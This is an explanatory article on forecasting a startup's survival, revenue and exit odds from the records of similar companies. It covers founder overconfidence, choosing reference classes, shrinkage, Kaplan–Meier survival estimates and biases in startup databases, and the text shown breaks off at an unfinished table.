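# Forecasting startup outcomes from base rates: survival, revenue, exit and the decision to continue, sell or start again

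## Forecasting a company from the record of similar companies

Reference-class forecasting means estimating how a project or company will turn out by looking first at what happened to similar ones, and only then at its own plan. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the ideas behind it in the 1970s, and road and railway planners began using it in the 2000s. The reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster uses, and the base rate is the share of those cases that reached a given outcome within a given time.

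The founder of an eighteen-month-old software company with a handful of customers and about $150,000 in annual revenue may want to know how likely the company is to reach $1 million a year, and whether that chance is worth two more years of work. Founders usually answer with a spreadsheet, projecting when revenue will reach $1 million from the number of sales calls they expect to make each month, the new customers those calls will bring in, and the revenue from each customer. They could instead find a few hundred companies that were once in about the same position and count how many reached $1 million. The two answers can differ widely, and the count is usually less encouraging.

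### The inside view and the outside view

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished singular information, which is evidence about the case at hand, from distributional information, which is knowledge of how outcomes vary across similar cases. For a new novel, the author, style and plot are singular information, and the sales figures of other novels are distributional. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scant and unreliable and distributional information is available. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo used "inside view" for a forecast based on the details and plan of the case, and "outside view" for one based on the record of similar cases.

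The standard illustration is a project Kahneman describes in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for Israel's Ministry of Education. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long a finished draft would take, and the guesses ran from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished and that he could not think of one that had finished in less than seven years. He rated this team slightly below average. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on. They took eight more years to finish the book, which was never used.

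Fox's own written estimate had agreed with everyone else's. Until Kahneman asked, he had not connected what he knew about other teams with what he expected of this one. But the story is very weak evidence that the outside view works, because Kahneman writes that the close match between Fox's figures and the result was "surely a fluke".

A plan succeeds on schedule only if nothing important goes wrong, and many things can. Kahneman and Tversky used the example of a building, which opens on time only if no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. Each problem is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be quite high. Suppose a startup's plan is exposed to twelve independent mishaps (a co-founder leaves, the largest customer cancels, and so on), each with a 5% chance. The chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. No founder can list all twelve in advance,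 but the record of past companies already includes them because those companies ran into them. Adding a few months to the plan as a safety margin rarely fixes the problem, because the new figure is still too close to the original.

### The three steps

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the idea into a procedure for large transport projects:

1. Choose a reference class of past, similar projects. It has to be broad enough for the statistics to mean something and narrow enough for the comparison to be fair.
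2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on enough cases.
3. Compare the project with that distribution, to find its most likely outcome.

Flyvbjerg's data show why planners wanted reference-class forecasting. Cost forecasts for roads were off by an average of 20.4%, those for bridges and tunnels by 33.8% and those for rail by 44.7%, and accuracy had not improved over the seventy years his data covered. Bad data or crude models should have produced errors that scattered around zero and shrank over time, but these errors did neither. In 2004 the UK's Department for Transport and the Treasury adopted reference-class forecasting for appraising large transport projects, which Flyvbjerg counts as the method's first practical use.

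Flyvbjerg blamed the errors on optimism bias, where forecasters fool themselves, and strategic misrepresentation, where they distort the numbers on purpose to get a project approved. Founders are prone to both, and it helps to distinguish them because the revenue projection in a pitch to investors is partly meant to sell. A founder who later uses that projection to decide whether to stay has started to believe the pitch. Flyvbjerg says the outside view bypasses both problems, but that seems too generous, since someone who wants a particular answer can still choose a reference class that gives it. Choosing the class is the hardest part even for an honest forecaster, and the next section deals with it.

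The third step looks trivial and isn't. A founder who has dutifully looked up the distribution will usually say that this company belongs near the top of it. Kahneman and Tversky had a rule for how much of that to believe. Start from the class average and move toward the gut estimate only as far as past gut estimates have deserved:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (gut estimate − class average)

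Here r is the correlation between such predictions and the outcomes. It runs from 0, where the predictions are worthless, to 1, where they are perfect. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies in a category where the average is 4,000. He believes he would pick the better seller of two manuscripts 80% of the time. Doubling that proportion and subtracting 1 gives 0.6, a rough estimate of r. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies.

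A popular version of this rule mistakenly uses r as the weight on the class average instead of on the forecaster's own estimate. In *The outside view*, Collins reproduces a passage from a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman in which a studio expects a film to take $95 million, the class average is $40 million and r is again 0.6. The passage gives the corrected forecast as 95 + 0.6 × (40 − 95), or $62 million. The original rule gives 40 + 0.6 × (95 − 40), or $73 million. If r is 1, meaning perfect foresight, the forecast should equal the studio's estimate, but the 2003 formula returns the class average.

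Knowing a company's particulars also narrows the range of likely outcomes less than one might expect. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single company is the range for its class multiplied by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between forecasts and actual outcomes. If r is 0.4, which is fairly good, the range is still 92% as wide as it would be if the forecaster knew only the company's class.

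The evidence that forecasting from similar cases beats a careful plan is weaker than the method's reputation suggests, at least in the founding texts. *Intuitive Prediction* states that nobody had systematically evaluated its procedures. Kahneman and Lovallo wrote that the outside view's advantage "should be obvious", in a passage that Hanson's *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005) takes from a book review. Some support comes from investing, which is closer to startups than railways are. In an exercise described in McKinsey Quarterly's *Bias Busters*, a private-equity team built a bottom-up forecast for one of its investments and arrived at a median expected return of about 50%. The team then filled in a table of comparable investments and found that its forecast was more than double the return on the most similar ones. The exercise doesn't show which figure was right. Collins also cites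 a 2012 study of private-equity decisions by Lovallo and colleagues, in which the outside view did better than reasoning from a few familiar analogies.

A method that pulls every estimate toward the average will almost never predict a huge success. This is a particular problem for startups, where a few huge successes can account for much of the money. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this limitation, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly labelling many ordinary ones as exceptional. An investor with a hundred companies may gladly accept those errors, but they are harder to accept for a founder, who has one company and a limited number of two-year stretches in a career.

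### How founders rate their own odds

The record of similar companies matters because founders tend to overestimate their own chances. The classic evidence is Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's *Entrepreneurs’ Perceived Chances for Success* (1988). In the spring of 1985 they surveyed members of the National Federation of Independent Business, an American association of small firms, and analysed the answers of 2,994 who had become owners in 1984 or 1985. The median owner had been in business for twelve months and worked 60 hours a week or more. The survey asked, "What are the odds of your business succeeding?", with eleven possible answers from 0 in 10 to 10 in 10. It then asked the same about "any business like yours".

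| Stated odds of success | Own business | Any business like it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean (out of 10) | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| 5 in 10 or better | 95% of owners | 78% |
| 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

In their two answers, 68% of owners gave their own business better chances than similar businesses, 27% gave both the same chances and 5% gave their own business worse chances. In the survival studies that Cooper and colleagues reviewed, between 50% and 71% of businesses closed or changed hands within about five years.

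That comparison is less exact than it looks. The survey did not define "succeeding" or set a time frame for it, and some of those older studies count an owner who sells at a profit after three years as a discontinuance. The sample also missed owners who failed in the first few months. The businesses were mostly not startups in the Silicon Valley sense, since 46% were in retail and about 30% of the owners had bought their business rather than started it.

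The gap between the two columns is harder to explain away, because the same people answered both questions about the same kind of business, but some of it could still be reasonable. Collins, in *Overconfidence*, describes someone who expects everybody to score 70% on a test and then learns that they scored 90%. They should raise their estimate for the others, since the test was evidently easier than expected, but not all the way to 90%, since some of the surprise was probably due to their own performance. They can therefore rate themselves above the others without making an error. An owner with a good first year might reason the same way.

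However, well-prepared owners were no more confident than poorly prepared ones, which suggests that this was not the main explanation. Cooper and colleagues tested nine characteristics that earlier research had tied to success, such as education, management experience, partners and starting capital. Together these accounted for about 1% of the variation in owners' stated odds. Owners who had been in business for sixteen months were also as hopeful as those who had just opened. Cooper and colleagues suspected that people talk up a choice once they have made it, and worried that such owners would find it hard to tell when to change course or close (see the later section on whether to continue).

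There is a deeper objection, which is that surveys of owners only ever reach people who chose to become owners. Suppose that would-be founders as a whole judge their chances without bias, some guessing too high and some too low. The ones who guess high start companies and the ones who guess low keep their jobs. A survey of the founders will then find too much optimism, although the population that produced them has no optimistic streak at all. So high stated odds need not reveal any general flaw in reasoning. (They are still too high. A founder who got in by way of a lucky overestimate needs the correction as much as a deluded one does.)

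In the laboratory experiment reported in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry* (1999), Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo had players decide simultaneously whether to enter a market with room for a fixed number of winners. The winners shared $50 and every other entrant lost $10, so the entrants as a group broke even with five losers and lost money with six. A random draw ranked the entrants in some rounds, and their scores on a test of skill ranked them in others. More players entered when the ranking depended on skill, which a taste for gambling doesn't explain, because it should encourage entry equally in both kinds of round. Players also guessed the number of entrants fairly well, so they were not simply forgetting about the competition but expected the other entrants to lose.

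In some sessions, the experimenters told volunteers beforehand that skill would affect their pay, deliberately allowing the self-selection described in the objection. The extra entry in the skill rounds was larger in these sessions. People who were good at trivia signed up because they thought they were better at it than most people, but overlooked that everyone else in the room had signed up for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect. Confident people do select themselves into the market, as the objection holds, but they fail to allow for their competitors having done the same. A founder who is more able than most people may well be about average among founders.

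Grieco and Hogarth argue that overconfidence "plays no role" and that people prefer uncertain bets in areas where they feel competent, though their own experiment did find reference group neglect. The original evidence is also narrow because most of the sessions recruited only men, which led Danková and Servátka (2019) to revisit the design in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*. Other entry experiments have found too many entrants in contests that look easy and too few in those that look hard, so the size of the bias probably depends on the kind of business. The cause matters less to a founder than the direction of the bias, which was the same in the survey and the experiment.

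### The outcomes to forecast

A base rate needs an exact outcome and a deadline, and "success" is neither. Five outcomes come up in what follows.

Survival means that the company is still operating at a given age. It is the easiest outcome to count but the least informative for a founder, because a business with flat sales and an exhausted owner still counts as surviving.

A revenue threshold is a yearly sales figure, such as $1 million, that a company reaches by a given age. Companies that sell subscriptions usually quote annual recurring revenue, or ARR, the yearly value of their current subscriptions. A company with 100 customers each paying $500 a month has an ARR of $600,000, even if half of them signed up last week and it has collected far less over the past year. A growing company therefore reaches $1 million of ARR well before it has collected $1 million in any twelve months, so a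 founder who asks about "$1 million in revenue" should decide which figure they mean.

Startups that take outside investment tend to raise it in rounds, selling new shares to investors each time. The early rounds are called seed, Series A and Series B, and each is usually larger than the one before. The graduation rate is the share of companies that raise the next round within a stated time, out of those that raised the previous one. It measures whether investors were willing to put in more money, which is related to how the business is doing but isn't the same thing. Some companies stop raising because they no longer need to.

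An exit is any event that ends the founders' private stake in the company, whether a sale, a stock market listing or a shutdown. In conversation, people often use the word only for good outcomes, but an exit rate that leaves out shutdowns isn't comparable with one that includes them.

The founder payoff is what the founders personally receive, and the headline price is a poor guide to it. Investors commonly hold a liquidation preference, which is a right to take a set sum from a sale before founders and staff get anything. Suppose investors put $8 million into a company for 40% of the shares, with the right to take either their $8 million back first or 40% of the sale price. Two founders hold 45%, split equally, and the staff hold 15%. If the company sells for $10 million, the investors take their $8 million and the founders get three quarters of the remaining $2 million. They receive $1.5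 million instead of the $4.5 million that 45% of the price would have given them. That is $750,000 each, before tax, for all their years of work on the company.

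## Choosing the companies to compare with

Any company can be classified in several ways. The founder's company, with $150,000 in annual revenue, is a new American business, a software firm, a subscription business and perhaps a company with outside investors. Each description fits a different set of past companies, and those sets had different outcomes. Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, defines the reference-class problem as the fact that an event's probability can change with how the event is classified. He argues that the problem arises on every major account of what probability means, so a founder can't escape it by calling the forecast a personal degree of belief.

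*Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (Theising, 2024) retells an example that the logician John Venn gave in 1888. Someone wants to know how long a fifty-year-old Englishman with consumption will live. They would get very different answers from the records of all men, of Englishmen aged fifty or more, and of consumptives. *Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth* (Theising, Wied and Ziggel, 2021) points out that Kahneman and Tversky's procedure has forecasters use similar cases but doesn't specify how to find them.

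### Four populations

Published startup statistics mostly describe one of four populations. *The Promise and Peril of Entrepreneurship* (Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues, 2022) links American tax and payroll records to follow every new business, about 4.1 million a year. The count described in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* covers only workplaces with paid staff, known as employer establishments. *What are the odds of making it?* (Poyar) uses the records of 6,525 software companies that track their subscription revenue with the service ChartMogul. *Dilution vs. Risk Taking* (Azevedo, Scheuer and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 157,669 American companies that had taken venture capital, which is money from funds that buy stakes in young companies.

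| Population | Who counts | When the clock starts | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new businesses (Fairlie and colleagues) | Every new US business that files taxes, including freelancers with no staff | First appearance in the records | The business still exists |
| Employer establishments (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | Each US workplace with paid staff, including new branches of old chains | First quarter with anyone on the payroll | The workplace still has staff |
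| Subscription-software firms with revenue (Poyar) | ChartMogul's customers, in many countries | First revenue | ARR reaches a set figure, such as $1 million |
| Venture-backed startups (Azevedo and colleagues) | US companies with venture capital, founded 1987–2025 | Founding date | A sale or stock market listing that pays shareholders something |

*A Tale of Two Startups* (Fairlie, Fossen and Lyu, 2025) reports that about 89% of new American businesses are nonemployers, with no paid staff besides the owners. Many are consulting businesses or side jobs. Including them makes a large difference even to a simple outcome like survival. Fairlie, Kroff and colleagues found that 33% of all new businesses lasted five years, compared with 46% of new employers in government figures.

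Part of that gap comes from when a business is first counted. If a business opens in 2001 and hires its first employee in 2004, the employer statistics record it as new in 2004, after it has survived three years in which many others closed. About a fifth of firms that hire a first employee operated without employees first. The establishment count also includes new branches of existing companies, such as a coffee chain's two-hundredth shop, which are not startups.

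The same company can count as a success in one dataset and a failure in another. Suppose a software firm raises venture capital once, becomes profitable at $2 million a year in revenue and never raises again. It counts as a survivor in the tax records and as having passed the $1 million mark in ChartMogul's data. But Azevedo and colleagues infer a shutdown after five years without funding activity, so the firm may appear in their data as a failure worth nothing. They also warn that their sources contain too many successful companies, which biases the results in the other direction.

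Other figures for venture-backed startups are measured from a funding round. *Series A to Series B Is the Hardest Startup Leap* (Walker, 2026) follows 10,562 companies from their Series A and counts a Series B as success. *Recent Seed Cohorts Are Graduating to Series A Faster* (Walker, 2025) does the same from seed to Series A. Both use data from Carta, which sells software for recording who owns a company's shares.

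### Picking candidate classes

The forecaster chooses the outcome and its date before choosing companies, because the outcome and date determine which similarities matter. For this founder, the outcome could be reaching $1 million of ARR within three years of first revenue.

The starting year matters much more for some outcomes than for others. Walker found that 40% of the companies that raised a Series A in 2020 reached Series B within two years, but only 15% of those that raised one in 2022 did. By contrast, about 15% of the ChartMogul companies that began selling in 2016–2019 reached $1 million within three years, compared with about 12% of later ones. Similarly, Fairlie and colleagues found that survival rates hardly differed between most industries, while the number of jobs created differed a lot. Comparing a new restaurant with other restaurants therefore helps forecast how many people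 it will employ, but helps little in forecasting whether it will survive.

The founder should then write down the candidate classes before looking up any of their rates. Rates in small classes vary a lot by luck, and a founder who sees them first will tend to keep the classes with high ones. Suppose the true chance of reaching $1 million is 13% in each of five separate classes of twelve companies. Each class then has about a 20% chance of containing three or more successes, a rate of at least 25%. The chance that at least one of the five does is about 67%. So a founder who looks up all five rates correctly and keeps the highest will usually start from a rate about double the true one.

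The companies in a class should match the founder's company on stage and business model. Stage matters because a rate that starts at first revenue includes companies that never got near the $150,000 this founder has already reached. Companies that had about the same revenue at about the same age are a better comparison. The revenue range should be centred on the founder's company, say $100,000 to $200,000, even if published tables use other brackets. Theising and colleagues point out that a firm near the edge of a fixed group may be more similar to firms in the next group than to most firms in its own.

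Poyar found that the chance of reaching $1 million within six months varied with business model. Software firms with average contracts of $10,000 or more were 40% more likely than usual to do so, AI-native companies were three times as likely, and companies with a self-serve product were less likely. A founder selling a $50-a-month tool that customers sign up for online would therefore overestimate their chances by using the rate for companies that sell large contracts to banks.

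Some evidence from much larger firms suggests that careful matching improves forecasts. Theising and colleagues used data on 21,808 American firms between 1950 and 2019. For each firm, they found past firms that were similar on one measure and used their later sales growth as the forecast. If the groups are well chosen, about a tenth of firms should have sales growth in the lowest tenth of their group, another tenth in the next, and so on. Past operating margins, the share of sales left after operating costs, were among the best measures to match on. Theising later matched on several measures at once, after condensing them statistically, and improved the results by 38% to 71%, depending on how far ahead the forecast was. Most of these firms had been on a stock exchange at some point, so the best measures for an eighteen-month-old startup may well be different.

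Founders should exclude comparison groups defined by success, however closely the members resemble their company. ChartMogul's *SaaS Growth Report* reports that the best subscription-software businesses reach $1 million of ARR in nine months, but notes that its milestone figures have survivorship bias because they cover only companies that reached the milestone. Poyar writes that startups which reach $1 million usually take two to five years, but only about a quarter of all the companies got there within five. A founder who reads "two to five years" as a forecast will think the main question is when the company will reach $1 million, rather than whether it will.

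Each criterion should be something the founder could have checked at the equivalent point in each company's life. A founder can use "software companies with $150,000 in revenue at eighteen months", but not "software companies that found a repeatable way to sell", because nobody knows yet whether the founder's own company will find one. Hiring staff and raising venture capital are also forms of success, so it is fair to require them only if the company has already done them. A founder who merely plans to raise money shouldn't base a forecast on companies that succeeded in raising it.

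Two or three reference classes are usually enough. One should be broad enough to give a reliable rate, and another should be as close to the company as the data allow. A third could match the company on something different, such as location or how it pays for its growth.

### Broad and narrow classes

A broad class has many cases, so luck has little effect on its rate, but many of its members are unlike the company in question. A narrow class has closer matches but fewer of them, so luck affects its rate more. With thousands of companies, chance alone will rarely move a 13% rate by more than a percentage point or so. If 3 of 12 close comparables succeeded, the observed rate is 25%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 57%.

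A reference class can always be made narrower. *Multitudinous outside views*, an essay by a superforecaster (one of the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament), uses the example of predicting how long Kim Jong Un will live. The class could be North Korean men of his age, dictators, or dictators of small countries. It could even be dictators of small nuclear powers who know what happened to Gaddafi after he gave up his nuclear programme, but Kim is the only member of that class. Theising sets a minimum of 20 members. The exact number is a rule of thumb, but a founder who can find only twelve close comparables shouldn't rely on them alone.

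They shouldn't throw them away either. The standard compromise is to move the rate in the narrow class part of the way toward the broad rate, which statisticians call shrinkage:

p = (k + m·p₀) / (n + m)

Here n is the number of close comparables, k is how many of them succeeded, and p₀ is the success rate in the broad class. The number m sets how much the broad class counts, as if the founder had found m more comparables that succeeded at exactly the broad rate.

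In ChartMogul's data, about 13% of companies reached $1 million within three years of first revenue. Suppose the founder finds 12 close comparables, 3 of which reached $1 million in that time, and sets m at 20. The 20 imaginary companies add 20 × 0.13, or 2.6, successes. The forecast is then (3 + 2.6) / (12 + 20), or 17.5%. If a fourth comparable had succeeded, the raw rate would have risen from 25% to 33%, but the forecast only from 17.5% to 20.6%.

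The formula resembles Kahneman and Tversky's correction for gut estimates, but its weight on the close comparables, n / (n + m), grows as the founder finds more of them. With 120 comparables and 30 successes, the forecast would be 23.3%, and the choice of m would matter much less.

With only twelve companies, the estimate depends quite a lot on m, which the founder has to choose. The choice should depend on how much true success rates differ between narrow classes within the broad one. If all kinds of software company had the same underlying chance of success, m should be very large, because any difference between a group of twelve and the broad class would be luck. If the kinds differed widely, m should be small, because twelve close cases would be more informative than thousands of loosely related ones. Under the usual statistical model for this formula, the typical spread of the narrow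 classes' true rates around p₀ is √(p₀(1 − p₀) / (m + 1)).

| m | Weight on the 12 comparables | Forecast | Typical spread of true rates that m implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 21.5% | 14 points |
| 10 | 55% | 19.5% | 10 points |
| 20 | 38% | 17.5% | 7 points |
| 50 | 19% | 15.3% | 5 points |
| 100 | 11% | 14.3% | 3 points |

The ChartMogul figures give a rough idea of a reasonable m. Poyar found that companies based in the San Francisco Bay Area were 70% more likely to reach $1 million within three years. On a base of 13%, that is a difference of about 9 points, which suggests an m between 10 and 20 for classes that differ in this way. Classes that differ only in starting year were a few points apart, so they need an m of 100 or more. This method is crude, but it is better than choosing m to get a pleasant forecast. The founder can also report the range. The forecast falls from 19.5%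 at m = 10 to 15.3% at m = 50, which may not be enough to change any decision.

The formula has two weaknesses that a better m won't fix. First, the broad rate may be wrong for this company in a known direction. The 13% includes companies that never reached $150,000, so if someone publishes a rate for all software companies with that revenue at eighteen months, the founder should use it as p₀ instead. Second, a founder who lists twelve similar companies from memory will mostly remember the ones that did well, and shrinkage corrects only for the list's small size. Theising and colleagues make the same criticism of earlier work that let forecasters choose similar cases by judgment. It is safer to use an old list, such as a product directory or a start-up programme's intake from several years ago, because whoever compiled it didn't know how the companies would turn out.

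### Reference class tennis

Critics of the outside view complain that people choose whichever reference class supports what they already think. Suppose one co-founder wants to close the company and points out that only 13% of software startups reached $1 million in three years. The other replies that theirs is a Bay Area company, and that about 22% of those did. The first then brings up startups with first-time founders, the second those with a paying customer in the first month, and so on. People call this reference class tennis, and some conclude that the co-founders should ignore classes and argue about the company itself.

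The usual reply is that forecasters don't have to pick a single class. *Multitudinous outside views* recommends consulting several, arguing that there is no single "outside view" because what counts as similar depends on a theory of what drives the outcome. Readers of the essay rightly objected that this doesn't explain how to choose between the classes or weigh them. A plain average can mislead because classes often overlap, so two that agree may be largely the same companies counted twice. In the example above, the 17.5% already includes the broad rate, so averaging it with 13% would count the broad class again.

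The essay's answer is that weights matter less than understanding what produces the outcome. For a startup, that might mean asking what limits its growth. If each sale takes nine months because hospitals buy slowly, other companies selling to hospitals are probably a better comparison than other companies in San Francisco. The co-founders can usefully argue about what limits growth, because the answer doesn't depend on which of them wants to stay.

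The disagreement is also smaller than the complaint implies. The co-founders are arguing over 13% and 22%, while the owners in Cooper and colleagues' survey put their odds of "succeeding" at about 8 in 10. An honest choice between classes will rarely produce odds close to that. If both co-founders would continue at either figure, they don't need to settle which class is right. If they would continue at 22% but close at 13%, it is worth spending a week looking for more comparable companies.

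## Turning incomplete records into rates

A founder who looks for more comparable companies will find many that started recently. Suppose the founder wants to know what share of companies reach $1 million of ARR within three years, and 40 of the 100 on the list are only a year old. If 8 of the 100 have reached $1 million so far, the three-year rate is probably higher than 8%, because the year-old companies have two more years to get there. Statisticians call it censoring when observation ends before the outcome is known.

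A fixed deadline can still understate success rates if some companies haven't reached it. *VCBench* (2025), a test of how well language models pick successful founders, allows eight years for success. It lists as a limitation that a startup founded in 2017 has had less time to succeed than one founded in 2012, and so looks worse than it should.

### The Kaplan–Meier estimator

In a sample of 100 companies, 20 close in their first year. Another 30 survive the first year but started too recently to have a known second-year outcome. Of the remaining 50, 10 close in their second year. What share of companies like these survive for two years?

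Counting all 100 companies gives a two-year survival rate of 70%, since only 30 closures are on record. This is too high because it counts all 30 young companies as surviving their second year. Dropping those 30 leaves 70 companies, of which 40 survived, or 57%. This is too low because it removes 30 companies that survived their first year but keeps those that started just as recently and closed in their first year.

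Kaplan and Meier published the standard solution in 1958, in *Nonparametric Estimation from Incomplete Observations*. Their method estimates the survival rate for each year separately, using every company with a known result for that year, and then multiplies the rates together. Suppose 80 of 100 companies survive year one, and 40 of the 50 survivors with known results for year two survive that year. The survival rate is 0.8 in each year, so the chance of surviving both is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%.

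For any number of years, the formula is:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

n is the number of companies that were operating at the start of a year and whose outcome for that year is known, and d is the number of those that closed during the year. The hazard rate, d/n, is the chance that a company still operating at the start of the year closes during it. The survival curve plots S(t) against age.

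An analyst can also get 64% by dropping every company that started too recently to have been followed for two years, whether or not it survived. If the example is scaled up tenfold to 1,000 companies and 375 of them are that recent, about 75 of those will have closed in year one, leaving 300 young survivors. Dropping all 375 leaves 625 older companies, of which 125 closed in year one and 100 in year two. The 400 survivors are 64% of 625. Kaplan and Meier called this a reduced-sample estimate. Poyar did much the same with ChartMogul's customers, counting a company toward each deadline only if it had been selling for long enough. The method is simple, but it discards the young companies' first-year data.

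With only 100 companies, the 64% has a standard error of about 5.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 75%. Both wrong answers fall inside that range. A larger sample would narrow the interval but wouldn't correct the error in either shortcut. The interval also assumes that companies close independently of one another. *Green production as a factor of survival for innovative startups* (2020) makes the same assumption when it applies the method to startups in Italy. When investors stop funding a whole industry, many companies close together, and the real uncertainty is larger.

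The method's main assumption is that companies no longer under observation face the same risks as those that still are. This is reasonable for companies whose records end only because they are young, but not for companies that stopped answering a survey because they were failing.

### When one outcome rules out another

Suppose instead that all 100 companies are old enough to follow for two years, and that the 30 that leave the record after year one are bought by larger companies. If an analyst treats those 30 as censored, Kaplan–Meier still gives 64% surviving and 36% closing. But only 30 companies closed. The extra 6 come from applying the other companies' 20% closure rate to the 30 acquired companies, which can no longer close because they no longer exist separately.

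Medical researchers have the same problem with artificial hips. A patient who dies can't later need the hip replaced, and *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty data* warns that treating deaths as ordinary censoring overstates how many hips will need replacing.

The right measure is the cumulative incidence, the share of all the original companies that have had a given outcome by a given age, allowing for other outcomes that may come first. For each year, multiply the share of companies that have had neither outcome by the hazard of the outcome in question, and then add up the years:

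- Year one: 100% of the companies are still independent and 20 of 100 close, which adds 20%.
- Year two: 50% are still independent and 10 of those 50 close, which adds another 10%.

So after two years, 30% of the companies have closed, 30% have been sold and 40% are still independent. The 70% that haven't closed include the companies that were sold, so 70% is not the survival rate. *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis* makes the same point about patients. If some companies are too young to follow for the full two years, the same sum works, using the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share that has had neither outcome.

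The 36% estimates the share of companies that would close if none could be acquired, assuming that the acquired companies would otherwise have done as well as the rest. That assumption could be wrong in either direction, because some buyers take strong companies and others buy what is left of weak ones. For a founder who might sell, the 30% is the more suitable figure.

Treating closures as censored overstates the share of companies that reach a revenue target, because a company that closes before reaching $1 million in revenue will never reach it. Suppose 40 of 100 companies close in their first year, and 12 of the other 60 reach $1 million in their second. The cumulative incidence after two years is 12%, but treating the closures as censored gives 12 out of 60, or 20%.

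### Missing failures and other defects

These calculations adjust for incomplete records but don't correct errors in them. Startup records are often wrong, and most of the errors make success look more common than it is.

Commercial databases report successes more reliably than failures. In *The Burden of the Nondiversifiable Risk of Entrepreneurship*, Hall and Woodward (2008) used data on 20,961 American companies with venture capital. They note that data vendors concentrate on funding rounds, stock market listings and expensive acquisitions, and are less likely to report shutdowns and cheap sales. After a wide search, they confirmed 3,180 exits worth nothing, and they presumed the same of another 3,904 companies that had gone more than five years without new venture funding. Worthless exits make up 30% of confirmed exits, or 49% when the presumed ones are included. Another 6,538 companies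 had no outcome yet, so Hall and Woodward estimated exit rates at each age from companies that had started early enough to be seen at that age.

Databases also list some failed companies as active. *Venture Capital Data* (Kaplan and Lerner, 2017) describes a check of two long-standing databases against outside records of forty venture funds' investments. VentureXpert listed fewer than 10% of the investments as defunct, when more than 20% were. The other database, VentureSource, left out some companies, and in the two funds where the researchers could compare the lists closely, most of the missing companies had failed. An analyst can catch mislabeled companies by checking their websites and filings, but this won't reveal companies missing from the database.

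Some companies enter a database only after they succeed. Early funding rounds often go unannounced, and *Lagged Deals and the Dynamic Nature of Venture Capital Databases* (2019) explains that many appear in the data only once the company raises more money. Retterath and Braun, in *Benchmarking Venture Capital Databases*, found that larger rounds are reported more often than small ones. Suppose 100 companies raise a seed round and 30 go on to a Series A. If the database eventually includes all 30 but only half of the other 70, the graduation rate appears to be 46% (30 out of 65) instead of 30%. An analyst can reduce this error by counting only companies that were in the database before their Series A.

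A dataset may also miss the beginning of every company's life, a defect known as left truncation. If 30 of 100 companies close in their first year, before anyone records them, and 14 of the other 70 close in their second, the recorded survival rate is 80%, but the true rate from founding is 56%. Yang and Aldrich (2012), in *Out of sight but not out of mind*, argue that ignoring this has biased research on failure rates, and Hunt and Lerner (2017), in *Tales Left Tails Tell*, make a similar complaint about research on business strategy. The usual remedy is to count each company only from the age at which it entered the record. The 80% then correctly estimates the chance that a one-year-old company survives another year, which is the figure the founder of such a company would want.

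Firms that sell services to startups, such as ChartMogul and Carta, lose customers when startups fail. Suppose 1,000 companies sign up, 130 reach $1 million within three years, and 300 cancel before then without having reached it. Counting the 300 as failures gives 13%, and dropping them gives about 19%. The lower figure is right if all 300 went out of business, but too low if some switched to a rival service and kept growing. Poyar doesn't explain how departed customers are counted in the ChartMogul figures. The methodology mentions "forward-filled data", which usually means carrying the last known figure into later months, so a company that left at $300,000 might be recorded at $300,000 indefinitely. Poyar also suspects that companies that track subscription figures are more likely to be serious businesses than hobby projects, which would push the rate up.

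Some errors make success look rarer than it is. *PHBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting which products launched on the website Product Hunt will lead to a Series A, looks up each company in the funding database Crunchbase. It found no matching record for about 80% of launches with a working website and counts them all as unfunded, although some of the companies had raised money. Crunchbase also dates a round by its announcement, typically one to three months after the deal closes, so a company that raised just before a deadline can appear to have missed it. Hall and Woodward's five-year rule and the similar one that Azevedo and colleagues use may also make success look rarer.

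Official statistics have fewer of these problems, but closures take time to confirm. In December 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) published counts of new workplaces up to the first quarter of that year, but of closed ones only up to the second quarter of 2024. A few datasets have a deliberately chosen success rate. *VCBench* uses 9%, rather than the real-world rate of 1.9%, because more successes make the test scores steadier.

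### Joining old and new cohorts

Even with perfect records, a founder has to choose whether to base a forecast on old companies or new ones. Only companies that started at least ten years ago have a ten-year survival rate, and they started in different conditions. Companies that started last year faced conditions closer to today's but have only a year of history.

Survival rates vary much less between cohorts than graduation rates among Carta's customers. *National Report on Early-Stage Entrepreneurship in the United States* (Fairlie, 2026) reports that the one-year survival rate of new workplaces with paid staff was 75.2% in 2009 (during a deep recession), 79.4% in 2019 and 77.9% in 2025.

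One way to combine the two is to take the rate for each stretch of a company's life from the most recent companies to have completed it, then multiply the rates, as Kaplan and Meier did. For ten-year survival, the first-year rate is Fairlie's 2025 figure. Axios (2025) reports that 51.6% of businesses opened in the year to March 2019 survived five years, and Fairlie gives 79.0% for that cohort's first year, so 65.3% (51.6 / 79.0) of the first-year survivors survived the next four. For years six to ten, Bureau of Labor Statistics figures show that 50.6% of the workplaces that opened in March 2013 were still operating after five years and 34.7% after ten.

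| Years of life | When the businesses opened | Share surviving that stretch |
|---|---|---|
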